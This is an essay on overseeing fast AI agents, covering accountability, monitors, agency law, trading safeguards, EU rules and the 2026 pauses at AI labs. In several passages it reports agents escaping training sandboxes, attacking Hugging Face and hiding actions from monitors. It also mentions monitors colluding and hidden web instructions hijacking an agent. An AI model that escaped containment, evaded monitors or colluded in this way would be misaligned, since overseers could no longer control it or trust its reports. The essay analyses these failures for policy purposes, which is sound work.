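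The essay also argues that leaders could cooperate to avoid losing control, because only a few countries and companies lead AI development, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger. In a comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that smarter advisers might not help. For example, in an arms race, each country's AI diplomat might try to commit to a threat first. A less sophisticated diplomat might reject a complicated agreement for fear that its country would eventually lose its power as a result. The researcher is uncertain whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter.

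Much of this disagreement depends on whether keeping people in charge takes resources once or slows a group's growth continually. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and one loses 5% of its resources once to make sure its AI systems follow human instructions. If both then grow at the same rate, that group stays 95% as large as its rival. If human control instead sets it back 5% relative to its rival every year, it is only about 8% as large after 50 years. The critics expect reliable AI systems to make the yearly loss very small, since an agent can compete without supervision and still use what it earns as its owner wishes. Approving every action would slow growth continually, and the effect would increase as agents get faster.

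The critics' argument is more reassuring for people who own capital or run governments than for everyone else. An investor who stops reviewing an agent's work may still decide what happens to the profits, but a worker whom the agent has replaced has no say over them. That worker may also have less influence over the government if it no longer needs their taxes.

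## Who holds control and answers for the harm

People who can no longer direct an agent may still want someone to answer for the harm it causes. A manager who approves every payment can stop it, knows what it is for and takes the blame if it was wrong. If an agent pays without waiting for approval, that power, knowledge and responsibility can end up with different people.

This can happen even inside one company. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes an episode at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, based on California's complaint against the company, whose allegations no court has tested. According to the complaint, an agent in a training run escaped its isolated environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing halted the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers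 intervened. An agent with a speed ratio of five can do ten hours of human work in that time.

When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the company knew about the attack, but only OpenAI could shut the agents down, and OpenAI did not yet know that they were its own.

Responsibility for an agent's mistake can be hard to assign. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, the company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have done the shopping themselves, and the airline could have asked for a human to confirm. Each can blame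 the others, and whoever pays for the ticket may have had no reasonable way to prevent the mistake.

### What each overseer can see and stop

Shavit and colleagues distinguish three parties: the developer, which trains the model; the deployer, which builds it into a product and connects it to tools; and the user, who gives the agent its goal. A company that runs agents for its own work is usually both deployer and user.

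| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop | How quickly | What it has to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Results, and any log the deployer provides | Their own agent | Minutes if watching, hours if not | Saved time |
| Deploying firm | Logs of every agent it runs | Those agents and their access to tools and money | Immediately through preset limits, otherwise minutes or hours | More output for each employee |
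| Developer | Use of its model on its own servers | Access to the model there, for all customers at once | Immediately through preset limits, otherwise hours or days | Revenue from use |
| Platform, exchange or payment network | Actions that reach its own system | Those actions | Fractions of a second | Fees, and smaller losses from fraud |
| AI monitor | Whatever its operator lets it read | Whatever its operator lets it halt | Usually seconds | Nothing itself, though its operator does |
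| State | What firms report and investigators find | Any firm within its jurisdiction | Usually months | Public safety, but also investment |

The user knows best what the agent was meant to do, but stopping it halfway can also cause problems. If the user stops an agent after it has sent two of five meeting invitations, two people will turn up to a meeting that nobody is organising. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents prepare a fallback before they start, such as a message telling the two guests what has happened.

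The deploying firm can prevent more harm than the user because it chooses the agent's tools, budgets and permissions. It also has a reason to set them generously, especially if outsiders bear most of the harm. Even a careful firm may not understand the model well enough to set good limits. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the EU's AI Act does not require developers to disclose enough about their models for hands-on oversight of agents.

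A developer can correct a fault for all its customers at once. It can also notice patterns that no single customer would see, as Anthropic did when it discovered the cyber espionage campaign through activity on its service. But it may not see what happens inside a customer's systems, and it cannot switch off a model that people run on their own computers. Cutting off access also interrupts customers whose agents are working properly, so a developer that is unsure whether an alert is real has a commercial reason to wait.

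A bank can reject a payment without knowing anything about the agent's plan, but it may be unable to tell a payment the customer wanted from one the agent made by mistake. Some banks have started to block outside agents from customer accounts entirely. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) quotes a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who explains that banks have no agreed way to verify an agent, check what the customer authorised or decide who is liable.

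Data-centre operators could also stop an agent by shutting down the computers it runs on. Shavit and colleagues propose this as a backup in case the user is unwilling or unable to stop the agent. The operators would need to know roughly what their customers were running, which could threaten privacy.

### The state arrives late

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, 126 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The state alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

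California depends on OpenAI for much of its information. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. California also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a separate demand for information by 15 states.

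California is seeking a court order against further incidents and civil penalties of $2,500 against each of two defendants for every violation. Penalties for eighty violations would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions, and if the court counted each one as a violation, the total would be $88 million. The court order may matter more than either sum because it could force OpenAI to change how it tests agents.

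A state can change what companies do next year, but it can rarely intervene while an agent is acting. Regulators in the European Union can inspect documents, enter business premises, order recalls and impose fines. But Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had only 125 staff in late 2025, across six units that had many duties besides agents. METR alone employed 30 people to study a narrower set of risks.

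### AI systems that watch other AI systems

An AI monitor is a second AI system that checks an agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, against what the user wanted. It can keep up because it reads as fast as the agent does, and the firm can run as many copies as it needs. If the monitor uses the same model as the agent and reads everything, it can double the computing bill. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss more. Shavit and colleagues warn that deployers competing on price will be tempted to cut back on monitoring.

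Monitors may also share the failures of the agents they watch. Developers often train models in similar ways on similar data, so an input that misleads the agent may mislead the monitor too. For example, a hidden instruction on a web page could take over the agent and then stop the monitor from reporting it. Blycha and colleagues cite studies in which models rated their own writing above that of other models, and others in which AI agents secretly colluded.

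Suppose two monitors each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one in 100 gets past both. If the second monitor misses everything the first one misses, one in ten still gets past both, and the firm gains nothing by paying for the second.

Adding a human doesn't guarantee an independent check. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused six of the planted commands that the automatic classifier missed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

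Blycha and colleagues recommend using a different model for the monitor and placing some checks in a different organisation. They would also let monitors that learn from experience restrict an agent's permissions or refer a decision to a person, but never grant new permissions. If such a monitor misses something, the agent still has only the permissions that people gave it. False alarms can still do harm, for example by stopping a delivery the firm has promised a customer.

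A monitor cannot pay compensation or go to prison, so someone has to answer for its mistakes. People also have to decide what happens after an alert. If California's account of 20 September is correct, OpenAI had the detection it needed but had not connected it to an automatic stop.

### When an agent's acts bind its principal

The law of agency governs people and companies that act for others. An agent has actual authority when the principal, the party it acts for, has given it permission expressly or by implication, and acts within that authority bind the principal. An agent can also bind the principal through ostensible authority, which arises when the principal's words or conduct lead someone else to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. Suppose a firm privately tells its buyer to spend no more than $500, but introduces him to a supplier as its purchasing manager. If he orders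 $5,000 of printers from that supplier, the firm will probably have to pay for them.

These rules do not fit AI agents neatly, because an AI agent is not a legal person. Courts and tribunals have so far looked for a person or company behind the software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares for bereaved passengers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

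The airline was responsible even though no employee knew about the conversation. That gives it a good reason to test the chatbot, since a wrong answer that costs $600 once could cost $6 million if the chatbot repeats it to 10,000 customers. But the case came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose decisions do not bind other courts. It concerned misleading information and did not settle whether an agent can commit its user to a contract that the user never saw.

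In the Singapore contract case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), two parties' programs had traded cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on Quoine's exchange. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and the court held that this broke its contract. Nobody had known about the prices when the programs traded, so the majority asked what the programmer had known when writing the program. Blycha and colleagues report that a dissenting judge called it a fiction to attribute the programmer's intention to the program at the moment it trades. That attribution is harder to defend when an agent chooses actions its programmer never considered.

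According to Blycha and colleagues, Anthropic told investors in the papers for its planned share sale that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions bind the user or the firm that deploys it. The company also warned that it could face claims itself, even if a customer had configured and supervised the agent.

### Trading rules that put control in one place

Financial regulators dealt with oversight at machine speed long before AI agents, and their rules are an early working model for it. In 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that give customers access to an exchange. Some customers had been sending orders under a broker's name that bypassed all of the broker's checks.

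The rule requires automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has a price or size that looks mistaken, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker must generally keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

RTS 6, the European rules for firms that trade by algorithm, has applied since 2018 under the MiFID II law. It requires limits on price, order size and the number of messages. A firm must be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, and its monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

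These rules work by giving the same firm the power to stop, the relevant knowledge and the responsibility. A broker cannot excuse a missing limit by saying the customer should have set one. The automatic limits act first, so the human with the kill function deals only with failures the limits let through.

Requiring limits does not ensure that they work, and a kill function cannot undo completed trades. SEC Rule 15c3-5 was already in force in 2012, when Knight Capital had a limit that could not stop orders. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule, less than 3% of what it had already lost from the fault.

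### Article 14 and its missing user

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or similar procedure. High-risk uses include recruitment and decisions about credit. An agent that buys groceries or writes ordinary software would usually not count as high-risk.

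Gardhouse and colleagues identify a gap between designing for oversight and carrying it out. The Act requires the company that supplies the system to build in oversight measures or tell the deploying firm what to do. The deploying firm is closest to the agent's work but has the lightest duties. It mainly has to appoint competent people, follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. The Act does not clearly oblige it to adopt complex oversight measures.

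They also argue that Article 14 assumes people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing it is technically possible. Both assumptions may be false if the agent finishes before anyone reacts or has already published private data. Article 14 sets no maximum response time comparable to the five-second limit for trading alerts.

The requirements do not apply yet. In June 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay gives companies time to prepare, and officials were still waiting for the technical standards explaining how to comply. But companies will choose many of their agents and working methods before then, and may be reluctant to change them.

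### Watching less and deciding more in advance

Noam Kolt, who co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, considers human monitoring too costly at the speed and scale of capable agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, his separate paper, *Governing AI Agents*, argues that human oversight is inadequate on its own because it requires people to check systems designed to outperform them. AI systems used as monitors are exposed to similar risks, and detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

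Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that regulators should have continuing information about how agents behave after release, more technical staff, and a central body that pools what different companies report. These measures would do little to stop a single fast action, but would help most when no single company can see the whole problem, for instance when a developer's model, a deployer's instructions and an outside tool combine to cause harm.

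Blycha and colleagues propose that people decide in advance what an agent may do. A responsible person would approve machine-readable legal terms, and software would check each proposed act against them. The software could allow the act, deny it, forward it or escalate it to a person. For example, if a firm's terms allowed payments of up to $1,000 to known suppliers, the person would see only payments outside those terms. A public register would link every agent to a legal person who answers for it.

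Kolt also thinks agents need new infrastructure and sees an opportunity for policymakers and AI companies to build it. Blycha and colleagues object to AI companies owning or operating the legal part, because those companies would then run the system that judges their own conduct. Both sides accept that people cannot watch everything agents do, but they disagree about who should hold power.

Terms written in advance can omit something that matters, a weakness that Wiener identified in 1960 and that Blycha and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal. For example, an agent could keep every payment under $1,000 and deal only with approved suppliers while misleading the firm's customers about prices. A second AI system could check its messages against a general ban on misleading people, but that brings back the problems of AI monitors. Blycha and colleagues have begun simulations to measure how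 much harm their design prevents but have not yet reported results. They expect the design to work better as more agents join the register, so the first firms to adopt it would get less protection than later ones.

### The moral crumple zone

Another risk is that the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and of the company that built it.

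In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for how it had assessed the risks. The driver alone bore criminal responsibility, although Uber had designed a job that required hours of attention with very little to do.

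A firm that uses agents can create the same position by putting one employee in charge of approvals. If that employee were as accurate as Anthropic's testers, they would approve most of the dangerous actions, and the log would show their name beside each one. Blycha and colleagues consider it a strength of their design that careless approvals can be traced to a named person. Such a record could help a court, but it could also make the employee look responsible for a workload that the firm chose.

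Suppose a reviewer has a one-in-seven chance of catching a mistaken payment of $1 million, and an automatic limit that costs $5,000 would block it. If the firm dismisses the reviewer after the loss, the next reviewer will have the same chance of catching such a mistake. If the firm has to bear the loss, it has a strong reason to buy the limit. Shavit and colleagues argue that accountability should encourage whoever can reduce harm most efficiently to do so, and that at least one person or organisation should answer for every uncompensated direct harm. A fair inquiry would therefore ask whether an attentive person in the reviewer's position had enough time and information to prevent the loss.

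### Whether power moves to those who write the limits

If nobody reviews each action, the people who set the standing limits and run the monitors may seem to hold the real power. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues that a chief executive's authority becomes nominal when an AI system carries out the strategy through thousands of small decisions that no human reviews. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how often executives lose influence this way.

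Whoever sets an AI agent's limits decides which actions go ahead and which ones a person hears about. If a developer's default settings refer only payments above $1,000 to the user, a user who never changes them has in effect accepted the developer's judgement about smaller payments. Blycha and colleagues expect software to learn from people's past decisions and propose new terms, so that even fewer cases reach a person.

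But limits restrict an agent without determining its purpose. A broker can block a customer's order, but it neither decides what the customer wants to buy nor keeps the customer's profits. A firm's owner can also replace the manager who writes its limits, as long as the owner understands the limits well enough to recognize that they are bad.

Several parties usually set limits for the same agent, and an action goes ahead only if all of them allow it. If a user permits payments of up to $5,000, the deploying firm $1,000 and the bank $500, the agent can pay at most $500. The bank has the most power over the agent's payments because its limit is the strictest. It loses much of that power if the user can move to another bank, unless every bank has the same rule.

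Formal authority over an agent gives someone real power only if the limits hold and someone understands the alerts. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote the limits for its agents and ran the monitors, but the agents got around the limits and staff misjudged what the monitors showed.

Power is most likely to concentrate where one organisation can change the limits on agents without anyone's consent, those limits are effective, and the people affected cannot go elsewhere. A few AI companies could reach that position if most firms relied on their models and monitors. Shavit and colleagues also warn that governments, especially authoritarian ones, could turn monitoring into a means of centralised control. An independent register of agents would reduce the AI companies' power, but if banks and airlines dealt only with registered agents, whoever controlled the register could decide which agents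 can do business.

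## Slowing agents down or helping people keep up

Whoever sets an agent's limits can also decide how fast it acts. Slowing an agent down lengthens the reaction window and leaves decisions with people, but it gives up some of the speed that made the agent worth using. The alternative is to use AI systems to help people understand the agent's work sooner. This shortens the control delay without slowing the agent, but it makes people depend on those systems.

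### The race for speed in trading

Suppose a firm is offering to sell a share at $10.00 when news arrives that makes it worth $10.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer while others try to buy at the old price. Most exchanges process messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the firm whose message arrives first gets the two cents, even if every firm saw the news at the same moment. Trading firms therefore pay for microwave links, special hardware and space beside the exchange's computers.

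Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured these races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Ordinary market data omit failed orders, so earlier researchers could not see who had lost. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

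Firms that post offers charge everyone slightly more to cover what they lose in races. Aquilina and colleagues put this cost at about £53 for every £1 million traded outside the races. No exchange had ended the races, so they used the size of the races to calculate that ending them would make trading 17% cheaper for investors. They also extrapolated that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

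Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, then executes all trades in that batch at the single price where supply equals demand. A firm with a lead of 100 microseconds benefits only if the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, or 0.1% of the time. Even then, several firms usually want the underpriced share and have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $10.02.

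Batching orders every 100 milliseconds makes firms compete on price instead of speed. An order waits 50 milliseconds on average, and trading programs can still do everything else they did before. In a submission to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argued that batching would also encourage firms to offer more shares at each price, making small flash crashes less likely. But 100 milliseconds is shorter than an eye blink, so batching gives people no time to intervene.

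Some exchanges have tried adding a speed bump, a short delay on incoming messages. At the American exchange IEX, it lasts 350 microseconds. The delay is the same for every message, so it does not change which arrives first, but it gives IEX time to update the prices of certain orders before a faster trader can exploit the old prices.

Rain disrupts the microwave links between Chicago and New York that give the fastest traders their lead. The economists Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found that trading became cheaper during these disruptions. Their result supports the claim that the race for speed is costly, though it doesn't show which remedy works best.

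### Limits on rate, spending and finality

People usually delay agents to give themselves time to react. Suppose an agent starts sending mistaken payments of $500 at two in the morning, and its principal notices at seven. At 60 payments an hour, it sends $150,000. A rate limit of four an hour would reduce that to $10,000. A daily budget of $5,000 would stop the agent after ten payments, regardless of how fast it made them or when the principal woke up. The budget would also block legitimate payments on a busy day. It has to cover all the principal's agents together, because a hundred copies with $5,000 each could spend $500,000.

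Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, propose enforcing such limits with a gateway between agents and a company's systems. The gateway would check each action in under 100 milliseconds, then allow, change or block it, or hold it for a person. They have not tested the design. The gateway could control only the agents the company knows about, and they cite a survey in which organisations actively monitored only 47.1% of their agents.

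A waiting period delays an agent's action after it has decided what to do. With delayed settlement, the agent acts immediately and can move on to other work, but the transaction becomes final later. This delay helps only if someone can still cancel the transaction. American share trades now settle one business day after they are made, but a settlement delay did not let Knight Capital cancel its trades, because they were binding from the start.

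If buyers had a right to cancel for free, an agent could order from ten suppliers, keep the best offer and cancel the other nine. Suppliers would then have to raise their prices or charge for cancellations.

### A delay for each kind of action

The right delay for an agent's action depends on how much of the loss from a mistake would be permanent and how much harm waiting would do. Suppose an agent runs a small firm's office and gets one in 1,000 actions of each kind wrong. The firm's manager is notified of every delayed action and catches half the wrong ones before the delay ends. Each check then saves, on average, 1/2,000 of the permanent loss that a mistake would cause.

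| Action | Permanent loss if wrong | Average saving from a check | Cost of waiting and checking | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a document that keeps old versions | $10 | $0.005 | $0.50 | None |
| Order $200 of returnable supplies | $20 | $0.01 | $1 | None, within a daily budget |
| Send a customer a price quote | $2,000 | $1 | $0.60 | 10 minutes |
| Pay a new supplier | $20,000 | $10 | $3 | One working day |
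| Permanently delete customer records | $400,000 | $200 | $5 | 30 days |

If the agent makes 500 edits, 20 orders, 30 quotes, two payments and one deletion in a week, the manager gets 33 notices instead of 553. At a minute each, they take about half an hour.

The result depends heavily on how often the manager catches wrong actions. If the manager caught only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the average saving would fall to 27 cents for a quote, $2.72 for a payment and $54 for a deletion. Only the delay before deletions would still save more than it cost.

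Some irreversible actions are easy to mistake for harmless ones. Reading a customer's file discloses its contents to the agent, and nobody can undo a disclosure, so the delay has to come before the agent gets access.

Delays also add up when one action depends on another. If a project needs five approvals in sequence and each takes a day, the project takes at least five days, no matter how fast the agent is. Approving all five steps as one plan would cut the wait to a day, but the manager would have to judge the later steps before seeing the results of the earlier ones.

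### Help with understanding and deciding

A delay helps little unless people understand more by the end of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that by default the world will have no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. It suggests using AI to improve how society reasons together, but predicts that some of the hardest decisions will come before anyone has a highly capable AI they can trust to help.

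The most familiar aid is a summary, which can reduce a day's reading to two minutes. The principal still makes the decision but no longer chooses which facts to consider. An exception report lists only cases that cross a threshold the principal has set, such as payments over $1,000. If the report is empty, the principal can't tell whether everything went well or the threshold was wrong.

A standing instruction is one decision that the principal makes in advance for many cases. "Always take the cheapest quote" may be a good rule until the cheapest supplier starts delivering late. If the instruction expires after three months, the principal has to reconsider it.

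An AI representative would learn someone's views and deliberate or vote on their behalf. Suppose 52% of a town's residents oppose a new road, and each has a representative that predicts their view correctly 90% of the time. If the representatives are equally likely to misread supporters and opponents, 51.6% of the votes would go against the road, so the outcome would be the same.

If the representatives predict every supporter correctly but mistake one opponent in ten for a supporter, they are right about 94.8% of residents, but the road wins with 53.2%. Errors in one direction are a danger if most representatives run on the same model. Residents might also have changed their minds after hearing from their neighbours, and a representative that only predicts their present views would miss this.

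A principal can test whether such aids still reflect their judgement by deciding a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's answers, which avoids people's tendency to agree with a recommendation they have already seen. If the agent makes 1,000 decisions a week and the principal disagrees with three of the 50 sampled, the best estimate is 60 disagreements a week, but a sample this small is consistent with anything from about 10 to 170.

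These aids keep principals using their own judgement if they can find where they disagree with the agent and act on it. A principal who never decides a case alone may eventually have no independent view to compare with the agent's.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed AI development itself. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service that ran its isolated training environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it made the announcement. Smaller training runs went ahead, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the pause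 had not halted all research.

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared that August to the caution period in a motor race, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted that the comparison is imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement.

OpenAI paused again in September after a model in training gained limited internet access. It then searched for flaws, largely by having teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and some moved between systems and reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

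According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. The title shares a phrase with "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of leading AI laboratories. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk because current models show the behaviour that worries researchers. A pause in 2023 would have achieved little, in Amodei's view, because models were then too weak to show it.

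Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and governments to seek agreement with countries such as China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that he prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Under this approach, a model that reached a certain capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing.

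On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days. It also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no safety incident caused the training delay.

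That delay was only partial, since smaller research projects continued. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

A 14-day wait costs less than 14 days of progress, because the older model can go on doing research. If a new model would make research *g* times as fast, a wait of *W* days costs

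*W* × (1 − 1/*g*) days

The two-week wait sets Anthropic back seven days if the new model doubles the pace, but just over two if the model raises it by only 20%. The wait therefore has more effect when self-improvement is strong, which is when Amodei most wants a limit. It also gives testers time to find a fault in a model before that model helps build its successor.

### Too little or too much

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait for each generation of models hopelessly inadequate, even on the optimistic assumption that six more generations lie ahead once self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would total 84 days, or 42 days of lost progress if each model doubled the pace. On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would mean six to nine months of lost progress.

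Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement, resuming slowly only if the negotiations fail. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

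OpenAI's leaders replied to Amodei's second essay within hours. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the article, reports that they proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show that its safeguards worked before moving to the next level. The leaders did not say what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

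Opponents of slowing down often question the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that favour it over its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI openly and most are wary of the industry. Jensen Huang also opposes a slowdown, but his company, Nvidia, sells the chips used to train AI, so he has a commercial reason to want more training. The leading laboratories might also have a commercial reason to want a slowdown, because it would give them a rest from spending ever more on new models.

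These motives are a reason not to let the companies choose the length of a delay, though they don't settle whether a delay would make AI safer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that federal rules should let states go further and should not protect companies from liability. But he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

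### Whether activity moves to those who do not wait

The main practical objection to any delay is that activity will move to places without one. Trading venues offer some evidence because firms can choose among many. IEX opened with its speed bump in 2013 and is still in business, so some traders were willing to use it. But it handles only a few percent of American share trading, and races continue elsewhere. Established exchanges make money from the race by selling fast data and space near their computers, so they have little reason to end it.

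A delay on one exchange can also affect trading on others. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying orders to trade at existing prices by one to three milliseconds, but exempted certain offers. Fast firms could see trades on other exchanges and withdraw their offers on Alpha before the delayed orders arrived. Haoming Chen and colleagues concluded that this raised trading costs across the Canadian market. Lisa Anderson and colleagues also studied the change but found no evidence of a market-wide effect. Together, these cases suggest that an exchange can add a delay without losing all its traders, but that the delay does not slow the rest of the market.

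AI development differs from trading because trailing labs learn from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that have already worked. If American labs held back each new model for six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

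ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to reduce the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it. Each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step took ten times as much, a laboratory that gave up half its computing power would fall behind by only about 30% of a step.

Anthropic's six-week delay is about a fifth of the estimated American lead, so Chinese companies would remain behind even if they did not slow down. Lifland wants years of slowdown, which would exceed the whole lead, so he considers an international agreement necessary. However, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China responded to the first calls for pacing by labeling the idea a "Cold War tactic".

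For ordinary agents, a delay is harder for customers to avoid if the bank imposes it than if the agent does. If one company's agent waits a day before paying a new supplier, an impatient customer can switch to another company's agent. Switching agents doesn't help if the bank holds the payment. A law requiring every bank to hold such payments would also keep customers from avoiding the delay by switching banks, but it would delay many correct payments.
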